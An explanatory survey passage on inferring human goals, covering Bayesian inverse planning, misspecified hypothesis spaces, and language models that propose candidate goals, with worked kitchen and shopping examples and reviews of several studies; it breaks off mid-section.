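# Using language models to propose and weigh possible human goals

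## Inferring a goal from a fixed list

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. A household robot has to do this when someone starts taking food off a shelf, and a booking program has to do it when a customer asks for a cheap flight without too many stops. Roboticists call the task inverse reinforcement learning, planning researchers call it goal recognition, and cognitive scientists call it inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the person's actions sensible. In most of this work, a designer lists the possible goals in advance and the machine chooses among them. Some newer methods keep much of the older techniques but use a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, to write the possible goals.

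A candidate goal is one of the machine's hypotheses about what the person wants. The hypothesis space is the collection of all goals that an inference method can consider. It is a fixed set if it is complete before the interaction begins, and an open set if the method can add, reword and remove candidates during the interaction.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem what is now its standard form, a game between a human and a robot. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. An optimal pair of strategies maximizes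 the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Whoever sets up the game has to supply the hypothesis space, which is the set of values that θ can take.

The robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without a record of past events. The human has a reason to teach the robot about θ. In one of the paper's examples, the players make office supplies, and a paperclip is worth θ while a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.52 who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot would take this as a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total reward of 47.8. If the same person makes one of each, and the robot takes that as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51.

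For goals in the everyday sense, the reward can be 1 in any state that satisfies the goal and 0 elsewhere. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) starts from this version, then extends the game to goals that change during a conversation.

### Bayes' rule over goals

The robot's belief about the goal begins as a prior, the probability of each goal before any evidence from this person. Each action then counts as evidence through its likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if a given goal were the true one. The posterior is the probability of each goal after the evidence. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write the rule in this form:

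P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products over all the goals in the space turns them into probabilities. In a kitchen example from the same paper, a chef sends a cook for two raw eggs. The eggs are useful for both a frittata and a soufflé, so the request does little to distinguish between them, and their relative probabilities depend mainly on the prior until a more informative action occurs.

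The likelihood needs a model of how people act. Perfect rationality is too strict, because a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. The usual choice is a formula in which people take better actions more often:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The formula divides by a sum over the actions available to the person. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. This model is called Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, trace it through psychology, economics and AI. They justify it on the grounds that, among all models of a person who on average comes within a fixed margin of the best reward, it assumes the least beyond that. It remains the standard model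 in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which also observes that most methods hold β constant. For a sequence of actions, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the likelihoods of the individual actions, assuming that the person's way of choosing stays the same throughout.

### What designers put in the space

A hypothesis space is often a short list of possible goals, such as the exits a pedestrian may be walking towards or the dishes a cook may be making. A closed, known list is still standard in much of goal recognition, according to *GRAIL* (2026), which learns a separate model of behaviour for each goal.

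The other common form is a vector of weights on features that the designer picked by hand. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes each flight by eight numbers for carrier, price and the like. A traveller's goal is a set of eight weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows 390,625 possible goals. The reward of a flight is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. When a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the weight vectors that would make that request likely. The vectors cannot represent a preference about anything outside the eight features.

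Designers had sound computational reasons for limiting the space of goals. Bayes' rule divides by a sum over every goal in the space, which the machine must compute. It also has to work out what a sensible person would do under each goal, which is itself a planning problem. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation needed for exact inference as the number of goals times the planning effort per step times the number of steps. Representing goals as feature weights keeps the sums manageable but leaves some preferences out, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains.

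A fixed list of goals can be very large. Most earlier assistance games had around ten goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. In simulation, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the human player had to place or break from about 200 to 158. But every goal is an arrangement of blocks in a grid, so the list cannot represent a player's preference for building the roof alone.

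### The oat face mask

Suppose a person in a kitchen fetches oats, then yoghurt, then honey to make an oat face mask. A machine is there to help, but the face mask is not among the three goals on its list: oatmeal, a parfait (layered yoghurt with honey and a topping) and a smoothie.

In a numerical example, the kitchen also holds milk, a banana and nuts. An item is worth 2 if the goal needs it, 1 if the goal can use it and 0 otherwise. We assume that β is 1, each goal has a prior of one third, and each trip is a fresh choice among all six items. Each of the three dishes needs two items, can use two others and has no use for the remaining two. Each needed item therefore has probability e² / (2e² + 2e + 2), or 0.33, of being chosen, compared with 0.12 for each usable item and 0.045 for each useless one.

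| Item fetched | Worth to oatmeal / parfait / smoothie | Oatmeal | Parfait | Smoothie | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| oats | 2 / 1 / 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| yoghurt | 0 / 2 / 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0% |
| honey | 1 / 2 / 1 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0% |

After the oats, oatmeal is the most likely goal. It no longer is after the yoghurt, because oatmeal doesn't use yoghurt, and the honey brings the probability of parfait to 79 per cent. A machine that acts on its best guess now sets out a tall glass and a spoon.

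The last column stays at zero because the face mask is missing from the list, so its prior is zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Even if the person carries the bowl to the bathroom mirror, Bayes' rule can only compare the three breakfasts by how well each explains that trip. If the list had included the mask from the start, as a fourth goal that needs exactly these three items and has the same prior as the rest, the mask would have finished at 60 per cent and parfait at 32.

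### Three kinds of misspecification

Misspecification is a mismatch between the inference model and the person. In the face mask example, the person's goal is missing from the list. A model can also be misspecified if it gives bad prior weights to goals on the list or represents behaviour incorrectly.

A missing goal is dangerous because the machine may still be confident in a wrong one. Bobu and colleagues point out that even methods that carefully track uncertainty only compare hypotheses with one another, without checking whether any of them is right. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down so that it carries cups closer to the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance to the table among the things people might care about. The robot therefore treats the push as evidence about something else.

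Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, measured the effect in a simulated world with two destinations. They removed the agent's true destination from the list of candidates and left the other, together with two decoys off the path. In all 200 episodes, a Bayesian filter that tracks one estimate per destination ended with full confidence in a wrong goal. Their own method, which learns from data how agents move, reached 90 per cent confidence in only 3 per cent of episodes, but it still placed 80 per cent on its top-ranked wrong goal on average. This happens largely because the division in Bayes' rule shares out all the probability among the listed goals, however poorly they fit. There are ways to detect that no candidate fits, but they would have little evidence to use in the kitchen, where parfait explains the three items about three times as well as picking at random does.

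Wrong prior weights are a milder fault, at least in principle, because evidence can correct them. If the face mask is on the list with a prior of 1 per cent and the breakfasts share the rest evenly, the three items raise it to about 4 per cent, and more evidence of the same sort would keep raising it. But the machine may act before it has enough evidence. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns building one of two block shapes. At the decisive moment, the human can place a block on the side or on top. The shape the human wants requires the side, while both placements are equally good for the other shape. A block on the side is therefore at most twice as probable under the true goal as under the wrong one, however rational the robot takes the human to be. If the robot began with more than two thirds of its belief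 on the wrong shape, doubling the odds of the right one still leaves it less probable, and the robot will build the wrong shape whatever the human does. The paper's remedy keeps the prior and changes the likelihood, so that the robot reads the human's move as a deliberate signal.

A wrong model of behaviour can distort the inference even when the true goal is on the list with a fair prior. The simplest error is a bad value of β. If the machine in the kitchen had used β = 2, the same three items would have put the probability of parfait at 96 per cent instead of 79. The person may also depart from the formula systematically. In a grid-world example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a second one is more steps away than they look ahead. Someone using the noisily rational formula would infer that the nearby reward is not much worse than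 the distant one. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person harmed the inference far more than the person's irrationality did.

The machine can also be mistaken about which options the person had. If the milk had run out, someone making oatmeal might have reached for yoghurt, and a machine that assumes there was milk will treat that choice as stronger evidence against oatmeal than it is. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a worst case in which the person's choice is, under the true goal, the worst of the options the machine thinks they had, so the machine's belief shifts towards the opposite goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) starts from the premise that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, and examines whether small errors in the model lead to only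 small errors in the inferred goal.

### Handing the list to a language model

A designer can tune β or collect data for a better prior. A missing goal is harder to fix because somebody has to think of it first, and *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) calls it unreasonable to expect a designer to anticipate every possible goal. The proposal is to have a language model supply the candidates, so that, given oats, yoghurt and honey, it can list making a face mask even though no designer thought of that goal. The same model might also supply the prior, by judging how common each goal is, and the likelihood, by judging how well each goal explains what the person said and did.

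An inference method then needs a way to add new candidates while it runs, and a common choice is a particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo. It keeps a small set of weighted hypotheses, called particles. When the person acts, the filter multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the action. Eventually a few particles carry nearly all the weight, so the filter resamples by drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) explains that strong particles may then appear several times while weak ones disappear. Resampling only copies existing hypotheses, so a filter that starts with three possible breakfasts cannot add a fourth this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore draw new goals at every step from a proposal distribution. Their task is to guess the word that someone is spelling with a tower of lettered blocks. When the blocks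 read "ink", a model of common letter sequences proposes "pink". Then the person puts a t on top of the loose p, which someone spelling "pink" would still need, so "pink" loses its weight and drops out. Each new goal's starting weight is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability of proposing it, so that a goal gains no advantage merely from being likely to be proposed.

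## Goals written in words

A particle in such a filter can be any description of a goal, including a sentence such as "make an oat face mask". A machine can calculate a reward directly from a set of feature weights, but before it can calculate one from a sentence, something has to work out which outcomes would satisfy the sentence. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate the form of a goal from its meaning, which they take to be how the goal ranks possible courses of action. The designer decides in advance how to get from form to meaning for feature weights, while a language model usually does this for sentences.

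### The open-universe assistance game

Ma and colleagues fit sentences into the assistance game by changing one part of it. In their open-universe assistance game, a set of goals takes the place of the single, unchanging θ, and both the number of goals and their content can change from one step to the next. The state of the game at step t is a pair:

(s_t, {θ_t¹, θ_t², …})

Here s_t is the state of the world, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and each θ is a goal in plain language. The rule that gives the probabilities of the next state now also gives those of the next set of goals. The robot's belief is now a probability distribution over these goals. The name comes from earlier planning models in which the number of objects is unknown to the machine, as when a shopping program has no list of what the shop stocks.

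In the running example, a shopper starts with the goal "buy cake ingredients" and, after some conversation, refines it to "vanilla cake for 12". The shopper adds "no dairy" in answer to a clarifying question and may later specify particular brands. As items go into the cart, the goals they satisfy are removed from the set.

Each goal g picks out a set S_g of states that satisfy it, and the reward is a count:

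r(s, G) = the number of active goals g in G for which s is in S_g

This rule gives every goal the same weight. Suppose the active goals are "vanilla", "enough for 12", "no dairy" and "pink candles", and the shopper is allergic to milk. A cart that has butter but is otherwise right scores 3, the same as a cart that lacks only the candles. The score also depends on how finely the list divides the goals. If candles, sprinkles and napkins are listed separately, the decorations count for three points and avoiding dairy counts for one.

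Removing satisfied goals causes a different problem, because the rule works better for things to obtain than for things to avoid. An empty cart contains no dairy, so "no dairy" is satisfied before the shopping starts. If that goal is then removed from the set, the robot loses nothing by adding butter later.

The formalism allows any reward that depends on the state and the full set of goals, so a designer could give allergies more weight than candles. But the designer would then have to choose numerical weights, which writing goals as sentences was supposed to make unnecessary. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a language model chooses actions after reading the likely goals and the conversation, so it can treat an allergy as more important even though the formula gives it no extra weight.

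### Four forms for a candidate goal

A method that works with language still has to choose how to write its candidates down. The cake could take any of these forms:

| Form | The cake in that form |
|---|---|
| Free text | "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy" |
| Template | BUY(CAKE INGREDIENTS) |
| Preference components | vanilla flavour; enough for 12; no dairy |
| Reward code | a function that returns 1 if the cart holds vanilla, at least 600 g of flour and nothing with a dairy label, and 0 otherwise |

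Free text is the most permissive way to represent a goal. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD, stores each hypothesis as a list of up to eight entries and instructs the language model to mix vague goals with specific ones. It also keeps a permanent placeholder for "some other goal", which it can favor when nothing on the list fits. Free text can include exceptions, conditions and prohibitions, but a planner can't run it directly, and two readers may disagree about what satisfies it.

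Templates remove most of that freedom. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write every goal for a joystick-controlled robot arm as ACTION(OBJECT), for instance Open(Oven), so the robot can look up code with the same label. The template has no slot for how much to do, how to do it, in what order, or what to avoid.

How much this loses depends on what people want. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games for a virtual model of a child's bedroom, then translated the 98 results by hand into small programs. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The programs contained 126 distinct structures. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, but 63 appeared only once. A few templates would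 therefore cover much of what these people invented but miss many unusual goals. The researchers themselves say that translating the games into programs probably lost something too.

A description of someone's preferences is easier to correct when it is split into components. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) infers a user's writing preferences from examples of their work. It splits "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed" into "write using conditional expressions" and "use emojis". A language model then rates how well each component fits each of the user's examples, from −2 to +2, and components that average below 0.25 are dropped. A wrong guess about emojis can therefore be removed without losing the guess about conditionals. In tests with simulated users, the split lists were closer in wording to the true preferences than unsplit descriptions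 were, but the texts written from them were about equally good. On a scale from −2 to +2, split lists scored 0.78 for summaries and 1.10 for emails, and unsplit descriptions scored 0.81 and 1.09. A plain list also doesn't show which component takes priority when two conflict.

### Reward code

Code is the most exact of the four forms. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write reward functions in Python from demonstrations, without a description of the task. The model first looks at states from expert demonstrations and writes a set of programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number. An evolutionary search then improves them. It scores each program with a fitness function:

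f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

D(s) is the probability, according to the reward r, that state s came from the expert. It equals exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π), where π is the probability that the agent in training gives to its action in s. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. The language model receives a parent's code and states that the parent scored badly, and writes a revised version. The search keeps the fittest programs and repeats. If necessary, the method also trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples, which can expose loopholes in the reward.

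In BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for GRACE to produce programs that scored all the expert states above the others. A single agent trained on GRACE's reward for many tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one trained on the true reward. GAIL, an imitation method that uses a neural network, reached 31 per cent with 2,000 demonstrations per task. GRACE did worse on a level where the agent must open the door that matches a key, which the researchers invented so that the language model could not have seen it before. Training on GRACE's reward led to 35 per cent success on that level, compared with 79 per cent for the true reward. In simulations of moving bodies, GRACE did slightly better than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on three tasks out of four, but did worse on the humanoid, whose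 state is a long array of numbers.

A person can read such a program, test it and correct it. Code handles thresholds and arithmetic well and can keep a record of past events, but it can only refer to things that its inputs represent. Sapora and colleagues give the example "navigate to the cat", which is hard to program from raw images because the code would first have to recognize a cat.

Demonstrations can also fit more than one program. In a task where the agent must open two doors in order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another, where the agent must sort coloured balls into rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Adding a suitable counterexample could fix these errors. But the search returns only its fittest program and gives no probabilities, so users can't tell from the result whether another goal fits the evidence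 equally well.

Writing a goal as code also forces decisions that a sentence leaves open, and the person who stated the goal may not have intended any of them. For example, one of GRACE's programs rewards an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone. It gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer hasn't started. It treats a number without a unit as minutes, and it defaults to 60 seconds if the request contains no duration.

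### When two sentences state the same goal

Suppose a language model adds the face mask to the three breakfasts but lists it twice, as "make an oat face mask" and "mix a skin treatment from oats, yoghurt and honey". When the mask was listed once, its final probability was 60 per cent and parfait's was 32 per cent. If the two wordings share the mask's probability equally, each gets 30 per cent, so a machine that acts on the most probable sentence sets out the parfait glass. If each wording instead starts with the same prior as each breakfast, the mask's total rises to 75 per cent only because it is listed twice.

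The usual remedy is to group sentences with the same meaning and add up their probabilities:

P(goal) = sum of P(sentence) over all the sentences that state the goal

The method has to assign the prior to the group, not to each sentence, to avoid inflating the prior as well. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses the same sum for answers to factual questions. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other, according to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

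Such tests make serious mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) checked common ones on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A general-purpose encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Models that judge whether one sentence implies another gave only 0.29 to pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The encoder's mistake is the worse of the two for a shopping assistant, because it could merge "a cake with nuts" and "a cake without nuts". Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder, which improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. But they trained it on answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and no such set of marked answers exists for what people want.

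Another option is to ask a language model whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) groups answers this way, comparing each new answer with one representative of each group. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The assumption can fail for goals. For example, "for 12" is close to "for about a dozen", which is close to "for 10 to 14", which is close to "for 10", but "for 12" and "for 10" don't mean the same thing.

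Abel and Ho's account suggests that two descriptions state the same goal if they rank courses of action in the same way. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" are similar, though the second is easier to plan from because it points to a dish to cook. But they rank skipping dinner differently, since it can reduce eating out without increasing cooking. The comparison also depends on the situation. If a shop sells only one dairy-free margarine, "no dairy" and "buy that margarine" lead to the same choice there, but not in a shop that sells several. An assistant can treat them as one goal for today's purchase, but should store them separately in its memory.

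Some goals overlap without being paraphrases. Anyone who wants a dairy-free vanilla cake for 12 also wants to buy cake ingredients, so the general goal must be at least as probable as the detailed one. Bayes' rule over a list of goals assumes that exactly one of them is true, so if a machine divides probability between these two, evidence for the detailed goal counts against the general one. GOOD gives each list a separate score, and the scores don't have to add up to 1.

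### From a sentence to a plan

Many planning programs take their goals in PDDL, a formal language used to list the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. Language models are fairly good at translating ordinary language into PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six of them on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 per cent of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96 per cent. Some failures came from ambiguous wording and others from gaps in the formal description of the game.

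Wrong translations are harder to notice. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, point out that a generated problem can be well formed and solvable and still contain the wrong goal. Their system accepts a translation only if a planner can solve it and a language model acting as critic finds no mismatch with the original description. Acceptance was often high, but agreement with reference versions varied much more. They saw the same pattern with the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

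Some of these disagreements may be harmless because one description can have several valid translations, so *PDDLCoder* (2026) executes the resulting plans and checks whether they reach the task's goal. Either way, the check requires a correct version of the goal, which an assistant doesn't have while it is still inferring what someone wants.

Ambiguous words make translation harder still. "Vanilla cake for 12" could mean a cake for twelve guests or for a child turning twelve. The rest of the conversation would normally settle this, but a machine that stores only the sentence loses that context. Context can also change which sentences are equivalent. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a question and a command that work as paraphrases in conversation.

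Other words have no sharp boundary in any context. One of Ma and colleagues' simulated shoppers wants a "cozy, nostalgic dinner", and another chooses food by tarot readings. The reward rule must give a yes or no for every cart, but nobody can say exactly which carts are nostalgic. This vagueness also makes success hard to measure. The differences between methods were smaller for groceries than for household robots or coding. The researchers attributed this to the many reasonable carts that would suit the same shopper.

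### How open is language?

Sentences can express some goals that a standard reward cannot. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that in any finite environment, there is some way of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward based only on the current state can reproduce. For example, someone might tell a robot to "paint both rooms the same colour" and not mind which colour it picks. Suppose the reward depends only on the current room and the paint the robot uses there. For two red rooms to score higher than a red room followed by a blue one, red must earn more than blue in the second room. But for two blue rooms to score higher than a blue room followed by a red one, blue must earn more than red in that same room, so no such reward can express the goal. A designer could fix this by adding the first room's colour to the state, but would have to think of it.

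But a sentence helps only if someone can find the right words. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared giving the language model their inferred descriptions with showing it the user's earlier texts. On summaries, the examples scored 1.07 and the descriptions 0.78, while on emails the two did equally well. Examples worked better for preferences about layout, such as writing in the style of a screenplay, and descriptions for tone. Using both gave the best results.

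This experiment probably understates the problem. The simulated users were language models that had received their preferences as short phrases, so suitable words existed for every preference, yet the method sometimes failed to find them. The experiment could not include preferences that nobody can put into words. People may know how they like a robot to hand them a cup without being able to describe it, and the robot may learn more from a push on its arm than from a sentence. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work where subtle patterns of movement matter, because it has to represent all behaviour in language.

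Finely graded preferences are hard to capture in a sentence. "Prefers cheap flights but dislikes stops" leaves out how much more the traveller would pay to avoid a stop. A sentence can include a figure, such as £40, but the traveller may not know it, and a few observed bookings might fit anything from £20 to £60. A machine using numerical weights can spread probability over that whole range, whereas one using sentences would need a separate candidate for each figure.

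## How a language model proposes candidates

A particle filter needs a source of new goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used letter statistics, which are enough to guess a half-spelled word but can't suggest what someone wants in a kitchen. A prompted language model can propose goals in almost any setting. The designer no longer has to list the possible goals, but still decides what goes in the prompt, how often to query the model, which answers to merge and when to stop.

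### What the model reads

Fu and colleagues describe all of these steps for their joystick-controlled robot arm, which must work out what the person is doing before it can help steer. An object detector turns the camera image into sentences that give each object's name, position and orientation. The language model reads these sentences, along with the goals the person has already completed and those the system has rejected. Once the oven is open, for instance, "put food in the oven" becomes a sensible proposal.

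The language model's input leaves out any object that the detector misses. It also leaves out the person's joystick movements, which change the weights of the goals already proposed and affect new proposals only through the record of completed and rejected goals.

In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) give the model more of the person's behaviour. For a robot that helps someone cook, the prompt contains the person's requests, the actions so far, the constraints of the environment and a one-sentence summary of the interaction. The summary names the likely dish, the stage of cooking, the items in use and sensible next steps. It is meant to keep the robot from overreacting to one ambiguous action, but it could also preserve an early mistake, since later prompts would repeat the wrong dish.

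In their shopping, household and coding tasks, Ma and colleagues show the model the conversation and the current candidate lists of goals, tell it that these lists don't quite fit, and ask for a couple of new ones. In a separate prompt, they ask which lists have become irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or repetitive and should be removed.

### Sampling, grouping and stopping

A language model generates text by drawing each piece from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Fu and colleagues use this to get a range of goals by sending the prompt in many parallel calls, none of which has access to the others' answers. A language model then groups proposals that name the same action and object in different words, such as Grab(Sponge) and PickUp(Sponge).

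The system goes through the proposals one at a time and stops when it estimates that it has seen most of what the model would propose:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed once / total proposals)

This is the Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. Here it estimates coverage, the probability that the next proposed goal will be one already seen. Goals that have come up only once suggest that others haven't come up yet. If three of 20 proposals are such goals, coverage is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85, and the system continues. If only one is, coverage is 0.95, which is the threshold for stopping.

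The system then drops any goal proposed only once and weights the rest in proportion to their counts. Suppose that, of the 20 proposals, nine were for opening the oven, six for picking up the sponge, four for pouring coffee and one for throwing the mustard. The system drops the mustard goal, and the other three start at 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19, or 47, 32 and 21 per cent.

The rule is unreliable when there are few proposals. With fewer than 20, even one goal that has come up only once keeps coverage below 0.95, so the system can stop only if every goal has come up at least twice. This can happen after two proposals. If both are Open(Oven), no goal has come up exactly once, so coverage is 1 and the system stops with one candidate. A model that proposes Open(Oven) 60 per cent of the time would do this in 36 per cent of batches. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026)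 warns that a stopping rule based only on this estimator may also halt too soon in a method for sorting data into clusters. Requiring a minimum number of proposals would help, but Fu and colleagues don't mention one.

### Coverage of what?

The estimate describes the model's own distribution, so a coverage of 0.95 means that another call with the same prompt would probably return a goal already on the list. It does not mean that the list has a 95 per cent chance of including the person's goal. For example, a person with oats, yoghurt and honey might be making a face mask. If the model only ever proposes breakfasts, coverage can reach 1 even though the face mask is not on the list.

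Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, state the same limit for their own estimates, which concern useful phrases to put in a prompt. The estimates cover what their sampling process has not yet drawn, and some phrases may be out of its reach altogether. They also estimate how many items are missing, which coverage can't show, because the remaining 5 per cent might be one goal or fifty. If f₁ items have come up once and f₂ have come up twice, the number still missing is at least about

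f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

With three goals proposed once and two proposed twice, this gives 3 × 2 / (2 × 3), or one more goal to find.

Both estimates depend on the grouping. If two wordings of one goal are put in separate groups, each may count as a goal that appeared only once, and the system keeps sampling when it could have stopped. If the grouping merges two different goals, coverage looks higher than it is.

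Some evidence suggests that models and people choose different goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a task from cognitive science in which learners set their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. This evidence is indirect, because choosing your own goal is different from guessing someone else's, but it suggests that 20 calls to one model are a poor substitute for asking 20 people.

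Fu and colleagues also use the counts as starting weights, so they treat a frequent proposal as a probable goal, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues correct for how easily each goal comes up. Using the counts this way is reasonable if the model proposes goals about as often as people have them, but there is evidence that it may not. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that repeated calls to models trained to follow instructions concentrate on too few answers, even when the same models can describe the wider distribution. For example, a model might correctly estimate that 60 per cent of people who fetch oats want oatmeal, but propose oatmeal in 19 calls out of 20.

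### Helping with the joystick

Once the robot has candidates, it compares the person's joystick input, averaged over one second, with the movement it would make for each goal. The likelihood is

P(input | goal) ∝ exp(β × (similarity + 1))

Similarity is 1 if the two movements point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An input in line with a goal is therefore e^β times as likely under that goal as one at right angles to it. No goal's weight can rise above 0.95. When a goal's weight passes 0.8, the robot starts to help, but its own movement makes up only a tenth of the combined movement, so the person can always override it.

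If the similarity is below 0 for every goal, the robot picks none of them and leaves the person in full control. The next prompt then includes a note that no goal fitted. The system can therefore detect that a goal is missing, which ordinary Bayesian updating over a fixed list cannot do. But the test only detects movements that point more than 90 degrees away from every candidate. When all the objects sit on a table in front of the arm, the direction to an unlisted cup will often be within 90 degrees of the direction to something on the list.

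The robot also needs a way to help with each newly proposed goal. A language model writes a short program for each one, and until a program exists, the robot assumes a straight line to the object. The robot records how the person steers through a task and uses the recording to write or improve the program for next time.

Twelve people tried the system, most of them young and half with some experience of robots. Each also used three alternatives, in varying order:

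- plain teleoperation, with no help from the robot;
- SAPS, which blends the joystick input with a pretrained robot-control model, and which participants told their goal aloud;
- CASPER, which also uses a pretrained model to anticipate goals but commits to a single guess.

Two of the three scenes were in-distribution. SAPS had trained on ten demonstrations of each task in them, and CASPER and the new system started with the same library of relevant programs. The third scene was out-of-distribution, so SAPS had no training on its tasks and the other two systems had no relevant programs. A task counted as a success if the participant finished it within 90 seconds.

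On the familiar tasks, the new system succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS and CASPER. It also predicted the person's goal more accurately than CASPER, which lost time because people had to override its wrong guesses. On the unfamiliar tasks, SAPS succeeded about 67 per cent of the time. With the new system, participants steered through the whole task themselves on the first attempt, and the success rate reached 100 per cent by the third. They made repeat attempts only with the new system, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

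The new system did about as well as plain teleoperation on success and completion time, but it reduced control time, the part of each task that people spent working the joystick. Participants seem to have valued this, since eleven of the twelve preferred the new system and the other preferred teleoperation. Eight ranked SAPS last, and participants complained that it resisted their inputs.

The study is good evidence that this kind of help can save effort. It is weaker evidence about open sets of goals, because the researchers didn't test the same robot with a fixed list. CASPER also proposes goals with a pretrained model, so the difference between the two systems may come from keeping several guesses and helping gently. The researchers also chose the tasks, so participants couldn't pursue unusual goals, and a language model will readily propose a task like "open the cabinet".

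### Why an open set can still miss a goal

Suppose each call proposes the person's goal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it is still absent after n calls is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a goal that comes up in 1 per cent of calls, this is 0.99²⁰ after 20 calls, or about 82 per cent.

| Chance of proposing the goal in one call | Missed after 20 calls | Missed after 60 | Missed after 300 |
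|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

Fu and colleagues' rule is stricter, because it drops goals proposed only once in a batch. If the model proposes a goal 1 per cent of the time, there is a 98 per cent chance that the goal won't come up at least twice in a batch of 20, and a 92 per cent chance that the rule will leave it out of all five such batches.

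The number p depends on the prompt. If we add to the prompt that the person has carried the bowl to the bathroom mirror, the face mask might go from 1 per cent of proposals to 30 per cent, and the chance that 20 calls all miss it would then be less than one in a thousand. Adding detail about what the person is doing can therefore help far more than making more calls.

### When more samples don't help

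Nobody can list all the goals a person might have, so it is hard to measure how many a model misses. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, measured coverage on artificial problems where a computer can list every valid answer. They used three tasks:

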